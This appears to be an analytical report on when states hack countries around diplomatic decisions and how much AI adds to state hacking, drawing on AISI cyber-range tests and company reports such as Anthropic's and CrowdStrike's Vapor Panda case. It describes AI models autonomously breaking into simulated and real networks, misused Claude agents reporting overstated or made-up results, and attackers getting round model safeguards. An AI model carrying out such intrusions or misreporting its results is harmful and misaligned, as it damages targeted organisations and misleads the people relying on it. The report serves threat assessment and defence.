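| Mongolia | Justice minister met an Asian counterpart, shortly after 15 September 2025 | Break-in at a law enforcement body, 15 September |
| Mexico | News of a trade investigation into its tariff plans, 25 September | Malicious traffic from two ministries' networks, within 24 hours |
| Honduras | Election, 30 November | Scan of at least 200 government addresses, 31 October |
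| Djibouti | A foreign navy's new escort group took over, mid-November | Break-in at a government network, late October |
| Thailand | King's state visit to Beijing, the week after the break-in | Break-in at a government department, 5 November |
| Czechia | President met the Dalai Lama, August; news that he would co-sponsor the Dalai Lama's birthday gala, early November | Scans of ministries, army, police and parliament in the following weeks; then a scan of the president's website |
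| DR Congo | Second spill by an Asian mining company, November | Break-in at a ministry, December |
| Panama | Local authorities demolished a monument, December | Likely break-in at about the same time |
| Venezuela | American forces captured the president, 3 January 2026 | Scan of at least 140 government addresses in the following days; likely break-in from 4 January |

Unit 42 calls these links correlations. Some are much stronger than others, and those based on scans are the weakest. The group scanned about four-fifths of the world's countries in the last two months of 2025, so most countries with an election or a summit that winter would have been scanned around the same time anyway. The Honduran scan was large, but in October the group was also scanning governments in at least eight other countries in the Americas. It had scanned more than 490 German government addresses in July and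 more than 600 European Union addresses in August, and Unit 42 names no event that would explain either scan.

The Czech scans are more persuasive because there were two and the second had a narrower target. The first, after the president's private meeting, covered much of the government, while the second, after the news about the gala, concentrated on the president's website. It looks as if the group was following the president's dealings with Tibetans. Axios' *Hackers breach 37 countries in ongoing espionage campaign* (2026) lists the Czech parliament and army among the organisations breached, but Unit 42 describes only scanning in these two episodes, so the break-ins may have come at another time.

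The best evidence that spying came before a scheduled event is from Thailand and Mongolia. In both countries, hackers got into a relevant government body soon before a meeting. Unit 42's report doesn't give details of the Thai visit, but a Reuters story in Insurance Journal (2026) says that a reigning Thai king made his first state visit to Beijing the following week. Neither case shows that the hackers took papers about the meeting. Unit 42 thinks the hackers in Thailand wanted economic and trade intelligence, which may or may not have been related to the royal visit.

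The timing is closest in Mexico, where Unit 42 considers a link with trade agreements "very likely". But malicious traffic coming out of a ministry's network shows that the hackers were already inside, possibly well before anyone noticed. According to Axios, China had opened the trade investigation. If the hackers worked for China, they could have known about it in advance, so the date of the news story is the wrong starting point. Advance knowledge is not a problem in the Venezuelan case, because the American raid surprised almost everyone. A large scan within days of the raid suggests that the group can respond quickly to events.

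The other links are looser. The Congolese break-in came weeks after the spill, and Unit 42 says only that the two could be related. In Indonesia, the break-in at a law enforcement body in mid-2025 came more than a year after the March 2024 counterterrorism pledge that Unit 42 mentions. Unit 42 suspects an interest in mining behind the break-ins in Brazil, Bolivia and Zambia, but it gives no date for the first two and only a year, 2025, for the third. Of the 35 countries that Unit 42 names as victims, only seven have a dated event and a dated break-in within about a month of each other. Unit 42 also includes only the events it thought worth mentioning.

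For a fairer test, analysts could list every election, state visit and trade hearing in a given month before looking at the hacking, then compare activity in those countries with activity in countries that had no such events. They would also need to allow for the overall increase in the group's scanning, which Unit 42 found was substantial over 2025, because any event late in the year would tend to have more scanning after it than before.

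Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 attributes the campaign with high confidence to a state-aligned group operating from Asia, based on its working hours, tools, language settings and targets, but does not name a country. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that a draft had linked the hackers to China, and that Palo Alto executives softened it for fear of retaliation. China had recently banned the company's software, and the company has staff and offices there. Palo Alto called the suggestion that this had influenced its wording "speculative and false". A researcher at its rival SentinelOne told Reuters that the activity fitted a broader pattern of campaigns linked to China.

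The victims include close economic partners of Beijing, such as Zambia and Djibouti, as well as American allies such as Japan and Poland. Unit 42 told Axios that no government agencies or critical infrastructure organisations in the United States or Britain were affected, and suggested that the group was trying not to attract too much attention. Unit 42 later reported that the group was still active and had recently concentrated on Central and South America.

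### Finland and Sweden join NATO

Finland's move is easier to study because its authorities publish regular counts. In March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, Finland's security and intelligence service, Supo, expected Russia to try to influence the debate on joining NATO and thought more cyber operations against Finland were likely in the coming months, according to The Barents Observer's *Russian cyber attacks, espionage pose growing threat to Finnish national security* (2022). On 8 April, attackers flooded the foreign ministry's website with traffic for about an hour. CyberScoop's *Denial-of-service disrupts Finnish government sites during Zelenskyy speech* (2022) reports that Finland did not name a culprit. Finland hadn't yet applied to NATO, so the Ukrainian president's speech to the Finnish parliament that day is the more likely trigger.

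No visible increase in attacks followed Finland's application to join NATO on 18 May 2022. The National Cyber Security Centre Finland (NCSC-FI) received fewer reports than usual that month of attacks that flood websites with traffic. Espionage attempts were as active in 2022 as the year before, according to *Information security in 2022* (2023), the annual review by Traficom, the agency that runs the centre. A few well-hidden intrusions into the foreign ministry could still have gone undetected.

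The first flooding attack that the attackers explicitly tied to NATO came on 9 August, when the American president signed the ratification of Finland's membership. The Finnish parliament's public websites were down for a couple of hours. Digital Watch's *Finland parliament’s website hit by DDoS launched by Russian hackers* reports that NoName057(16), a group of pro-Russian hacktivists (politically motivated hackers), claimed responsibility and cited the NATO bid. A quarter of the year's reports of flooding attacks came in December, seven months after Finland applied to join. Traficom attributes part of the rise in reports over 2022 to publicity, which made organisations more willing to report attacks.

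On 4 April 2023, the day Finland joined NATO, the country's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-FI) received seven reports of attacks that flood websites with traffic. Many pages of the parliament's site failed to load, according to an Associated Press story carried by LatestLY, and NoName057(16) called the attack retaliation for joining. NCSC-FI's *The National Cyber Security Centre Finland’s weekly review* (2023) recorded a few more reports in mid-April, then about a month of calm until attackers flooded the websites of Finnish port organisations on 17 May. Reports rose again in the autumn, but Traficom's *Information security in 2023* (2024) found that flooding had no significant impact on Finnish organisations that year. Finland detects more than 10,000 such attacks a year, or about 27 a day, so the seven reports reflect what organisations thought worth reporting on a day of heightened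 attention.

Major ransomware and similar attacks on functions critical to Finnish society rose from a low number in 2021 to more than a dozen in 2022, and the increase began in July. A Finnish official told The Record that ransomware cases had risen as much as fourfold, though none was disruptive enough for the public to notice. Criminals seeking money carry out most ransomware attacks, and neither figure shows that a government was responsible.

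Supo, the Finnish security and intelligence service, said that Russia had turned to hacking because human spying had become more difficult. Its statement appeared in NCSC-FI's *Cyber threat level remains elevated, targeted attacks have become more frequent* (2023), published less than three weeks after Finland joined NATO. European governments had expelled hundreds of Russian officials since the invasion of Ukraine. These expulsions would have pushed Russia towards hacking whether or not Finland joined NATO, but comparing attacks before and after it joined would make membership look like the cause of the increase in hacking.

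Three years after joining NATO, Finland still faces Russian and Chinese espionage. In its 2026 review, Supo notes Russian interest in how membership has changed the country, but says Finland is not at the centre of Russian influence operations because Russia's resources are tied up in Ukraine, according to BB.LV's *Finnish Counterintelligence Exposes Superpower Activity* (2026). In a separate statement issued through NCSC-FI, Supo warned that Russia could redirect hackers against Finland once the war subsides. If it does, the attacks could come years after Finland's decision to join, much later than most analysts would look for them.

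Sweden joined NATO eleven months after Finland, but DDoS attacks, which flood systems with traffic, hit it well before then. Netscout, an American company that sells protection against such attacks, saw one of 500 gigabits per second on Swedish government systems in May 2023, the month after Finland joined. Patel reports in *Sweden Continues to be a Prime DDoS Target as They Join NATO* that the foreign minister hinted on 14 February 2024 that Hungary was about to approve Sweden's membership. Netscout counted 636 attacks the next day, 315% more than on the same date in 2023.

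Infosecurity Magazine gives a different Netscout figure for 15 February, 1,524 attacks, and reports a peak of 2,275 on 4 March, three days before Sweden joined and 183% above the same date a year earlier. The two percentages imply about 153 attacks on 15 February 2023 and 804 on 4 March 2023. These figures may have been counted differently, but a single day in the previous year is a poor baseline either way. In early 2023 Sweden was also facing attacks that hackers justified by the burning of a Koran in Stockholm.

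Data from Cloudflare, which also sells protection against flooding, support the general picture. Yoachimik and Pacheco (2024), in *DDoS threat report for 2024 Q1*, found that attacks on Sweden rose by 466% after its acceptance into NATO and compared this with the pattern around Finland's accession. The attacks Cloudflare handled worldwide rose by 50% in a year, so general growth can't explain most of the Swedish increase. But Yoachimik and Pacheco don't say how many attacks Sweden received before the rise, and Cloudflare assigns each attack to the customer's billing country. Sweden appears in none of the report's lists of the most attacked places that quarter, while Norway, a NATO member since 1949, is among the ten with the highest share of network-level attack traffic.

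Patel also mentions that Russian hackers disrupted Swedish government operations with ransomware. The best-known such attack hit the Nordic IT company Tietoevry on 20 January 2024, more than three weeks before the minister's hint and three days before Turkey's parliament approved Sweden's membership. The attack cut off payroll and personnel systems that many Swedish agencies used. The Akira ransomware gang was responsible, and no public evidence suggests that NATO was a motive.

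Attributing the floods to a state is difficult. Hakmeh, Moynihan and Prakash (2026), in *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account*, place hacktivists such as Killnet between groups that Russian intelligence commissions and private companies that willingly supply hackers with infrastructure and services. Many of these intermediate actors have Moscow's tacit approval or share its ideology, while some act entirely independently. In December 2025 American prosecutors described NoName057(16) as a covert project involving staff of a centre that Russia's president had set up. Patel's list of likely culprits in Sweden also includes Anonymous Sudan, which many researchers took for a Russian front until 2024, when American prosecutors charged two Sudanese brothers with running it.

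### Switzerland, a country that joined nothing

Switzerland faced the same kind of flooding without joining an alliance. It adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia at the end of February 2022, but the best-known attacks came more than a year later and coincided with events involving Ukraine. On 12 June 2023, NoName057(16) took several federal websites offline, three days before Zelenskyy addressed the Swiss parliament by video. On 17 January 2024, it flooded federal sites with traffic the day after he appeared at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The group cited Davos, but Switzerland had also agreed two days before the attack to host a peace conference on Ukraine, which could have been the trigger. Federal sites were attacked again shortly before the conference opened at the Bürgenstock resort on 15 June 2024. The damage was minor each time, mostly short interruptions to public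 websites.

A count of every attack on the Swiss government in June 2023 would include one with no evident connection to Ukraine. In the same week as the first floods, a ransomware gang published federal documents stolen from Xplain, a software supplier to the Swiss police. The gang had broken in during May and wanted money. The leak harmed the government far more than the floods did.

The cases of Finland, Sweden and Switzerland suggest that flooding attacks follow visible support for Ukraine more than membership of an alliance. NoName057(16) needs a news event to attach its message to, and a summit in a neutral country works as well as a country joining NATO. Traficom observes that the group celebrates its attacks even when the target's website keeps working. The group's stated motives call for some caution, because it attacks somebody almost every day and can usually find a recent decision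 to complain about. When it attacked Finnish political parties' websites in 2025, it cited the Finnish president's ceasefire proposal. Odessa Journal quotes another explanation, that the attackers were targeting the regional and municipal elections a few days away.

### Iran's attack on Albania

Albania suffered much more damage than Finland, Sweden or Switzerland. On 15 July 2022 hackers wiped and encrypted government computers, and the government shut down its online services. It had closed many service counters that spring and moved almost all public services online, so citizens had few alternatives. Microsoft, which helped investigate, estimated that the attack destroyed less than 10% of the affected network.

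Between 2013 and 2016, Albania took in about 3,000 members of the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an exiled Iranian opposition group, at the request of the United States. The attackers left messages criticising Albania for sheltering the group, which was due to hold a large conference at its Albanian camp on 23 and 24 July 2022. The attack came at least six years after Albania decided to accept the exiles and eight days before the conference. Microsoft also saw it as retaliation for recent cyberattacks inside Iran, which Tehran blamed on Israel and the exiles. A before-and-after comparison can't distinguish between these explanations because they all predict an attack in the same month.

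The FBI and the American cyber defence agency CISA later found that the hackers had entered the Albanian network about 14 months before the July 2022 attack and had been copying emails for roughly a year. Iran was evidently spying on Albania long before it decided to do damage. An incident database that dates the operation to July 2022 would leave out the earlier spying.

On 7 September 2022 Albania publicly blamed Iran for a cyberattack and broke off diplomatic relations. The United States, Britain and NATO supported the accusation, which Iran rejected. Two days later, hackers attacked the Albanian police system that records border crossings. This second attack followed a diplomatic move more clearly than the first, though the United States also imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry that same day. *Cyber Diplomacy through Official Public Attribution* (2025) uses the Albanian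 case and EuRepoC's data for 2000 to 2023 to argue that repeated public accusations can build a shared standard for what states condemn. For a small country considering such an accusation, the second attack is also a reminder that hackers may still have access to its systems when it speaks out.

### Countries that recognise Taiwan

A country can recognise either Beijing or Taipei as the government of China, but not both, so changing recognition is an unusually clear diplomatic move. There is still little evidence on whether hacking follows such a change. Honduras switched from Taiwan to Beijing in March 2023. The scan of its government systems on 31 October 2025 came 30 days before an election in which, according to Unit 42, both candidates were open to switching back. If the scan was linked to the election, the hackers were interested in a possible switch that had not yet been decided. Unit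 42 doesn't list Honduras among the countries whose systems the group entered, so there is no known damage.

Switching recognition from Taiwan to Beijing doesn't seem to end Chinese spying. In December 2021, when Microsoft seized websites used by a Chinese group it then called Nickel, it listed victims in 29 countries. They included Guatemala and Honduras, which still recognised Taiwan, and Panama, the Dominican Republic and El Salvador, which had switched to Beijing in 2017 or 2018. The list doesn't date each intrusion, so we can't tell from it whether switching reduced the spying.

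The timing of an attack can easily mislead an analyst about its motive. In March 2024, hackers stole thousands of government documents from Palau, a Pacific island state that recognises Taiwan, days after the United States approved a new long-term funding agreement with it. Palau's president blamed China, which denied involvement. The hackers left ransom notes, and a criminal gang claimed the attack, so neither the culprit nor the connection with the agreement is certain.

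Two years later, a group aligned with China targeted hotels in Palau. ESET's *APT Activity Report* (2026) links the operation to Chinese efforts against fraud gangs, which increasingly use Palau as a base. ESET found a similar campaign against Chinese-speaking people connected with fraud in Sri Lanka, which recognises Beijing. This strengthens the case that the Palau operation was about policing fraud rather than Palau's recognition of Taiwan.

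### Announcements and pending decisions

Minor disruption follows public acts closely. Most of the floods above came within three days of a speech, a vote or a summit, and the attackers often said which one had provoked them. An attacker who wants attention gains little from flooding a ministry's website when the country is out of the news. However, Finland's historic NATO application in May drew no noticeable response, and the month of calm after its accession suggests that a diplomatic move can bring a short burst of attacks without changing the usual level for long.

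The evidence on destructive attacks is much weaker because they are rarer. The second attack on Albania came two days after it broke off relations with Iran, but the first had more than one possible trigger. Both also depended on the hackers already having access. A government can decide overnight to punish another country, but its hackers may first need a year of undetected intrusion.

The timing of espionage fits pending decisions better than completed ones in Thailand, Mongolia and perhaps Honduras. In Mexico, the activity appeared after a tariff announcement, but the tariffs were still only planned. Nearly all of this timing evidence comes from one company's account of one group. It shows when the hackers became active, but not whether countries facing a decision suffered more espionage than others. Chinese, Russian and other hackers also run campaigns that continue for years regardless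 of diplomatic events.

A government considering a move needs to prepare for the two kinds of attack at different times. It can expect attacks on its public websites around the announcement and can arrange protection for that week. The search for spies needs to start when officials begin drafting the proposal, because an intruder who has read the drafts may have no reason to do anything visible at the announcement.

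## How much AI adds to a state's hacking

A government that knows when to expect hackers still has to judge how much more they can do with AI. Some of the evidence comes from controlled tests in which a model attacks a simulated network. Testers can record every step and its cost, but the tests involve no state attackers or active defenders. The rest comes from company and government investigations of real intrusions. These show that states use AI, but not what the same hackers would have achieved without it.

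In the latest tests, models found ways into a network that the testers had not planted, while investigators of real intrusions report almost only familiar methods.

### Tests on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges. Working alone, a model has to plan and carry out an attack of many linked steps on a range, recovering when something fails.

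In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, made by the American company Anthropic, became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI had planted a route through the network and estimated that a skilled person would need about 20 hours to follow it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up in a field that was already advancing quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and an attack on a second simulated network in three of ten. These early simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

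AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can finish on their own. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Over a year, tasks become about 2.8 times as long at the slower rate and about 5.9 times as long at the faster one. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

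AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the most demanding test so far, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted attack route. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models started with network access but no login, and AISI told them only to take full control of the part of the network that held the research.

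| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost of model use | – | $429 | $168 |

All three models come from OpenAI, which released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that this compares passing a test with building one. AISI was more struck that the two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and made their own tools, which no model had done in AISI's earlier ranges.

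The model succeeded in all twelve runs, which rules out luck as the main explanation, but it may not always succeed. If its true success rate on this network were 78%, it would still succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty.

The test was easier than a real intrusion in several ways. Zero Energy had automatic protection but no security team to watch for intruders and respond. AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections, which worked badly inside the simulation, and the systems lacked recent security updates. A setup error also let the models reach more of the internal network at the start than AISI intended. The test was harder in other ways, because it lacked the cloud services, old equipment and employees who make mistakes that give an intruder more ways into a real company. AISI regards the result as a minimum, because a bigger budget or a person steering the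 model could improve it. It didn't measure how much the models would help a human hacker, which is what an analyst would most want to know.

The missing defenders might stop many attempts, but the low price would let an attacker keep trying. If a live security team stopped 49 out of 50 attempts and each attempt cost $168, the model use behind each successful intrusion would cost 50 × $168 = $8,400, which is little for an intelligence service. This figure leaves out other expenses, such as people's time, and the risk that a failed attempt will warn the victim.

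A second test, by Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for AI developers, showed a smaller gain. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol at finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, called Elite. A state with the newest model may therefore still fail against the best-protected targets, though few ministries in middle powers are likely to be that well protected.

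### From the test to a state's hands

AISI tested these models without their safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse to help with hacking. OpenAI told the Guardian that it had tightened the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra before launch. It offers a more permissive version only to approved security users. A foreign intelligence service would have to get around those controls, steal the model or wait for an open-weight one of similar ability.

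Open-weight models may not take long to match the hacking ability of leading closed ones. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that AISI found open-weight models about seven months behind the leading closed models on The Last Ones, and about four months behind in the narrower comparison its title refers to. If the seven-month gap held, an open-weight model would match November's GPT-6.2 Astra around June 2027. But AISI warns that the measured gap doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps.

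Open-weight models can also be far cheaper. AISI paid about $85 to run Anthropic's Opus models through 100 million tokens of a range test. (A token is a chunk of text, roughly a short word.) The same number of tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models. These are prices per attempt, and a cheaper model may need more attempts.

A model's hacking ability in tests doesn't show that anyone uses it to hack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* covers sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests, yet its release led to no catastrophe. This is a fair objection to predictions of immediate disaster, but it applies less to espionage, because a successful spying campaign can go unnoticed for months.

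### What the AI companies found

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) was the first detailed account of a state using AI agents to run an espionage operation. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and judged the hackers to be a Chinese state-sponsored group. They used Anthropic's Claude model to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. The targets included government agencies, large technology companies, banks and chemical manufacturers, according to *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025).

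Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told the Wall Street Journal that people stepped in only at a few points, to approve the next step or question a result. If the hackers' time had been the only limit, a team still doing 20% of the work could have run five times as many operations, and a team doing 10% could have run ten times as many. The real gain was probably smaller, because people had to read the stolen documents and check Claude's results, which were sometimes overstated or made up. Several security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for them to check its claims.

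Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The main espionage case concerns a Russian-speaking operator whose activity Anthropic considers consistent with Midnight Blizzard. The US government has linked that group to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, according to *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Internazionale.

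The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and showed a recurring interest in military drones. The hackers copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole the development software for a drone's vision system. They also took mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a regional intergovernmental body.

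Two targets were well outside that pattern, a Southeast Asian government body concerned with shipping and a North African government technology authority. From the North African authority, the hackers took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies. Anthropic doesn't name the country or explain why a Russian-aligned operator wanted the records. They could help an intelligence service identify people who travel or do business abroad, but that is a guess.

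AI helped at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It also checked whether security products detected the hackers' software and rebuilt it when they did. Detection normally slows hackers down because they have to replace their software. Anthropic thinks that capable hackers could now, at least in theory, replace it faster than defenders can respond. This would most hurt countries that rely on antivirus software and have few people watching their networks.

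In a second case from the report, two undergraduates in Hunan, China, ran AI agents against about 50 organisations and retrieved citizen records from a Southeast Asian government agency (The Next Web, *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*). One of their projects identified more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month (Otto, 2026, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*). Such cases make attribution harder, because an analyst who treats skilled hacking as a sign of state involvement would probably have blamed a government.

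Anthropic warns that its cases are the most notable it found and aren't typical misuse. But none of the hacking cases involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, so the real operations used weaker models than the ones AISI was testing by the end of 2026.

Google sees a different group of hackers, those who use its Gemini models. In February 2026 its threat intelligence team reported that groups backed by China, Iran, North Korea and Russia were using Gemini to research targets, write lures and solve technical problems. One Chinese group had used it to collect information about particular people in Pakistan. Google had not seen any state-backed group gain abilities that fundamentally changed the threat. Most of what it described was AI assistance like that Bitdefender suspects in the SilkParasite campaign. Google's findings are probably a better guide than Anthropic's to what ordinary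 state hackers were doing at the time, but they predate the first success on The Last Ones by two months.

### The Vapor Panda campaign

On 29 October 2026 the American security company CrowdStrike published *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign*, about a Chinese state-backed group that the company has known about since February 2021. Another company, Trend Micro, tracks overlapping activity as Earth Estries. In the 11 days from 17 October, the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries.

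The hackers used ARTEX, a system of AI agents designed to let organisations test their own defences. Some agents planned and others carried out the plans, working on many organisations at once. Behind them were DeepSeek and a commercial model that CrowdStrike hadn't identified. A person supervised and stepped in to direct the agents, so this was an agent-run operation. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) lists the most prominent targets:

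| Region | Targets |
|---|---|
| Latin America | Foreign ministries |
| Europe | One country's presidency, prime minister's office and foreign ministry, with its defence, justice, finance and intelligence bodies; a Belgian telecoms company |
| Middle East | An interior ministry, and at least one foreign ministry |
| Asia | A foreign ministry; a telecoms company in the Philippines |
| United States | 19 organisations in medicines, semiconductors, defence, nuclear energy and finance; a telecoms company |

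CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, that in the 15 years the company had tracked such activity, a person at a keyboard had typically issued up to 40 commands an hour. With ARTEX the rate could exceed 1,500, more than 37 times as fast. But that is a peak rate, and agents may issue many useless commands, so the hackers didn't necessarily learn 37 times as much in an hour.

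The agents also used a lot of computing. In a single intrusion, the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens, roughly 19 times the total that GPT-6.2 Astra used in a typical run on Zero Energy. At the price AISI paid for DeepSeek V4-Pro, those tokens would cost about $17. The hackers may have used another version or paid a different price, and their other agents added to the cost. Even at fifty times that amount, the computing would have cost much less than the wages of the people it replaced.

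### 140 organisations or nine

CrowdStrike told Kapko that it considered about 70% of the targets compromised, which gives the figure of about 140 in the CyberScoop headline. It confirmed what the hackers did after getting in at only nine organisations. This is compatible with the larger figure, which counts every target CrowdStrike considered compromised.

| Organisations | What CrowdStrike found |
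|---|---|
| More than 200 | Vapor Panda targeted them |
| About 140 | Either a confirmed break-in or evidence that gave moderate confidence of one |
| At least 12 | Attempts to obtain working logins, at organisations other than the nine |
| 9 | Confirmed activity after the break-in, such as exploring the network |

CrowdStrike's count of 140 combines confirmed break-ins with probable ones, and the published figures don't give the split. If 40 were confirmed and 60% of the other 100, judged with moderate confidence, were real, the true number would be 40 + 60 = 100. Both the split and the 60% are invented, but the example shows how far off the count could be even if CrowdStrike made no error.

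Two things could plausibly explain why the nine is so much smaller. CrowdStrike believes Vapor Panda's established job is to gain access for later use, so the group may have entered many networks without going further in most of them. CrowdStrike may also have been unable to see inside most of the victims' networks, since many victims were presumably not its customers. If the first reason explains most of the gap, the damage so far is limited but could grow. If the second does, the hackers may already have read much more than anyone has confirmed. An analyst in one of the 14 countries should search the network after a possible break-in, but count the harm only once there is evidence of what the hackers took.

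For a rough comparison, the group behind the 37-country campaign that Unit 42 described broke into at least 70 organisations in about a year, or roughly two every 11 days. Vapor Panda worked about four times as fast if only its nine confirmed cases are counted, and about 66 times as fast if all 140 are. Neither figure measures the effect of AI, because the comparison is between a burst of activity and a year's average, and the other group may have used AI as well. The result also depends heavily on which count of victims an analyst chooses.

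CrowdStrike's counts suggest that the method is spreading. The company detected about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, before the month ended. These counts include only its own detections, which rise when it learns what to look for. According to Kapko, Microsoft attributed a separate set of ARTEX attacks, including one on a software supplier's customers, to a different Chinese group, Storm-0940.

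### Old weaknesses and partial views

Meyers said that these attacks showed nothing new apart from their speed and scale. Britain's NCSC reached a similar view from its own cases. On 24 November 2026 it reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI, across several sectors, and named ARTEX as the tool getting the most attention. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC attributed the lower costs largely to widely available hacking tools combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of commercial ones.

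Three weeks earlier the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned of a possible unprecedented rise in incidents, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could now find long-neglected weaknesses at scale. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, adds that experts had not yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws. That seems inconsistent with the marked rise reported on 24 November. Hackers may have switched existing operations to AI without increasing the total much, or the annual review may have relied on older data.

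The NCSC has fairly consistently predicted that AI will make attackers more effective. In May 2025 its analysts judged it almost certain that AI would help attackers exploit known flaws by 2027, increasing attacks on systems that lacked the latest fixes. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) forecasts more speed, scale and efficiency but little change in attackers' goals. In November 2026 the agency extended its projections to 2028 in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, and it expects AI to make it possible by then to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. Horne had previewed this judgement in June, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

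If the NCSC is right, AI helps state hackers most against countries that neglect routine security, and the motives for hacking a country stay much the same. In June Horne said that many serious incidents were still possible "because the fundamentals are not in place". A ministry that leaves known flaws unfixed for a year was already easy to hack, and AI mainly raises the chance that someone will do it.

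AISI's results are a reason not to rely on this view for long. In Zero Energy the models did original research, but the field evidence contains hardly any. State hackers may be using weaker models. They also have little reason to develop new methods while old ones still work, and investigators would find a new method harder to recognise. The NCSC itself responded to the Zero Energy result with a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, so it doesn't assume the absence of new methods is permanent.

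Each organisation that reports on AI-enabled hacking sees only part of it. Anthropic can examine misuse of Claude and Google can examine misuse of Gemini, but neither has such records for open-weight models. CrowdStrike sees mainly its customers, which may be one reason its report contains so much detail about American targets. The NCSC hears from British organisations. None of them is well placed to notice AI agents inside an Indonesian or Kenyan ministry, and none has published a comparable account of AI use by American or British intelligence. The companies also benefit from attention to the threat. CrowdStrike sells protection against AI agents, and an AI company that reports a dangerous misuse of its model also advertises how capable the model is.

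### Grading a claim that AI was used

Analysts should rate the evidence that hackers used AI against a country separately from the evidence that AI made a difference. There is often strong evidence that hackers used AI but little evidence that it made a difference.

1. What is the evidence of AI use? The model company's own records and transcripts recovered from the hackers, as in the Vapor Panda case, are strong evidence. Untidy code or smooth prose is weak evidence, because people produce both.
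2. Which parts did people do? An operation in which people broke in and used AI only to translate a letter deserves a low second grade.
3. What does the number count? Organisations scanned, targeted, probably compromised and confirmed as compromised can differ more than tenfold, so the analyst should write down the confidence attached to each.
4. Compared with what? A claim that AI made hackers faster needs a figure for the same group, or a similar one, working by hand. Without one, the second grade should be low.
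5. Would the attack have worked anyway? If the hackers used a flaw that the victim could have fixed months earlier, AI probably added speed or reach rather than ability.
6. If the claim comes from a test, what was missing? The analyst should look for active defenders, safeguards and a realistic starting point, and should check whether the hackers in question could obtain that model.
7. Who could have seen it, and what do they sell? A finding is stronger when a second organisation with different customers has found the same activity independently. Several news stories about one company's report count as one source.
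8. Who carried it out? This needs its own confidence level. ARTEX is available to many groups, and the students in Hunan managed work that once suggested a state, so neither the tool nor the skill is enough to name a government.

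## Which countries cheaper hacking adds to the target list

An intelligence service that can hack much more cheaply can attack its usual targets more often, or attack organisations that used to be too minor to bother with. Uncommitted countries have more to fear from the second, since many of their organisations have been safe mainly because they attracted little interest.

### When an intrusion is worth trying

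An intrusion is worth trying when its chance of success times the value of the target to the attacker exceeds its cost. The least valuable target worth attacking is therefore:

minimum value = cost ÷ chance of success

With a 20% chance of success, an intrusion that costs $50,000 is worthwhile only if the target is worth at least $250,000. If the cost falls to $1,000, a target worth $5,000 is enough. Intelligence services have to make a similar comparison when they decide what their staff will work on, although they don't value foreign ministries in dollars.

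Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that AI will expose companies that neglect security. Many firms run old software, install fixes slowly and employ few security staff. Only 32% of British businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Attackers have left most such firms alone because skilled hackers are scarce and had better targets, so neglecting security seemed a reasonable risk. Murphy and Stone expect that to change because attackers can now delegate much of the work to AI. A small country's land registry is in much the same position as these companies.

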